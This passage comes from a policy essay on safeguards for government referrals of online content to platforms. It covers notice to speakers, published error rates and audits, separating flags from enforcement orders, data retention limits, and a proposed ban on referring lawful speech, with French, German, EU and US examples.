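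Hagerty's bill has understandable exceptions for law enforcement and national security, but they are broad enough that they could hide messages like the FBI's 2020 hack-and-leak warning. A register of contacts with platforms also would not have revealed the reports on foreign students, because immigration officials sent those to the State Department.

### Telling the speaker

The Oversight Board and the Santa Clara Principles also call on platforms to tell users when a government prompted a removal. The Digital Services Act entitles authors to the reasons for a removal, but not necessarily to the name of whoever sent the flag. This safeguard is meant for people in the position of most of those on the GEC's list, who learned of it from a journalist almost three years later.

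Police and intelligence services object that notice would alert suspects. This is true of some referrals and justifies delaying notice in those cases, but not abolishing it. German investigators must normally inform people of covert surveillance once doing so no longer endangers the inquiry. The same rule could apply to referred posts, with a judge approving any long delay.

Giving notice to the owners of suspected fake accounts and sites can also help identify the fakes. During the municipal election campaign, Viginum reported fake local news sites that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia, had built using AI-generated articles. Dougan had created almost 120 for France since the summer of 2025. AFNIC emailed the supposed owners to ask them to confirm their identities. In 99% of cases nobody answered, and it suspended the sites. The process took about six days, according to Brillant's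 evidence to the Assemblée nationale. A real local journalist would have had a chance to reply before losing the site. But six days would be too long in the last week of a campaign, and a real owner on holiday could miss the email.

### Published error rates and audits

Under the revised Santa Clara Principles, companies should publish how accurate their automated systems are, including differences between languages and types of content. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to report indicators of accuracy and possible error rates. Some companies have reported how often they reverse automated decisions after an appeal, but that measure counts a wrong removal as correct if the author doesn't appeal.

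Governments that use or receive automated flags rarely publish even this much. Sylvie Josserand, a member of parliament for the far-right National Rally, argued that officials exaggerate the danger of false information, citing a September 2025 Viginum report that put it at 0.16% of the time French people spend on media. If 0.16% of posts were false, the detector in the worked example would have a precision of less than 3%. The figure measures time rather than posts, but it suggests why a service would do better to look for coordinated fake accounts than for false statements.

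The work involved is a weak reason not to measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. A random sample of 400 flags estimates it to within about five percentage points, and checking them at ten minutes each takes 67 hours. Measuring what the software misses takes much more work, because false posts are rare among those it didn't flag.

The objection about adversaries is stronger. If a government revealed that its software caught 90% of fake networks in French and 40% in Breton, an operator would know to work in Breton. An agency could instead publish its precision, which shows how many of the flagged people are innocent, and give its catch rates only to an auditor. Precision is much less useful to an adversary.

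Large platforms in the EU must have independent audits every year, but they choose and pay the auditors, which raises doubts about the auditors' independence. A state body that picked its own auditor would face the same doubts. Disagreements over what counts as disinformation also affect any audit, so two people should label each sampled post and the agency should publish how often they agreed.

### Separating flags from orders

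Paragraph 31 of the European Commission's draft guidelines would separate the power to flag from the power to order, which Brazil's electoral court combines.

Viginum's flagging is formally separate from enforcement. It cannot close an account or cancel an election result, and Roche insisted that only a judge, after the vote, can decide whether interference distorted it. But platforms know that Viginum supplies evidence to Arcom, and that this evidence can support a case that ends in a fine. Separating flagging from enforcement works better if the flagger states plainly in its notices that platforms can refuse them without consequences, as CISA did.

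The usual objection is delay, because a lie can do its damage in an election while one office writes to another. A French law of December 2018 partly addresses this by letting a judge decide within 48 hours whether to stop the spread of false information during a national campaign. It was first used in May 2019, when two Communist politicians asked a Paris court to make Twitter remove a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, who had claimed that protesters attacked a hospital. The court refused because, although the minister had exaggerated, the tweet had some basis in real events and nobody had shown that bots or paid promotion had spread it.

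The procedure gave both sides a quick answer from someone who had not made the complaint, and the opposition could use it against a minister. But forty-eight hours is slow for a viral post, and the conditions are so strict that few requests are likely to succeed. The law covers only national elections, so nobody could use it in the 2026 municipal campaign. Roche wants to extend it to other votes.

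### Limits on keeping and sharing data

France's original four-month retention limit and the 30-day limit in the draft German law on the KIVI scanner are both meant to keep an alert from becoming a file on a person. Limits on sharing are meant to prevent a related problem, in which information collected for one purpose reaches an agency with a different purpose, as happened with Canary Mission's profiles.

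Investigators object that they need to keep old data. Storm-1516 has run for years, and Viginum can link a new operation to it in six hours only because it knows the network's habits. If Viginum deleted everything after four months, it would have to start again each time. The government used this argument for the longer period in 2026. It is a good argument for keeping technical data, such as web addresses, server details and the names of confirmed fake accounts, but a poor one for keeping posts by people who merely replied to or shared something. A decree can set different periods for the two kinds of data.

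Sharing is harder to limit once Viginum has published a report, because the police and intelligence services can read it and use their own powers to investigate the people named in it. The practical safeguard is for Viginum to leave out the names of users it has not tied to the operation.

### A ban on referring lawful speech

The strictest proposal would bar officials from acting on lawful speech at all. In March 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 206 for a version of this rule for notices to platforms, which would have barred federal employees from using their positions to press platforms to suppress lawful speech. The Senate did not pass it. The draft German law on KIVI would limit regulators' referrals to certain suspected crimes. Such a rule would have stopped most of the reports on foreign students, because the people who wrote them often suspected no crime.

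The strongest objection is that a lawful post can be the visible part of an unlawful act. A ban that covered the Polish adverts, for example, could have stopped the question of who paid for them from reaching prosecutors. But besides the adverts' message, NASK had evidence of the accounts' spending. A workable rule could let officials refer such conduct if they name the suspected offence and give evidence for it other than the opinion expressed.

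Officials will still make mistakes about what is lawful, as staff at the German portals sometimes did. A ban that punished every mistake would discourage people from reporting real threats, so it should penalise only officials who knowingly refer lawful speech, and require officials to delete lawful speech referred by mistake.

The ban's protection also depends on the law being reasonable. It would not have protected Mariya Avagyan, because her comment was an alleged offence under Russian law. In Germany it would allow referrals for insulting a politician. In countries with broad speech offences, the other safeguards have to provide more of the protection, and courts have to be willing to strike down those offences.
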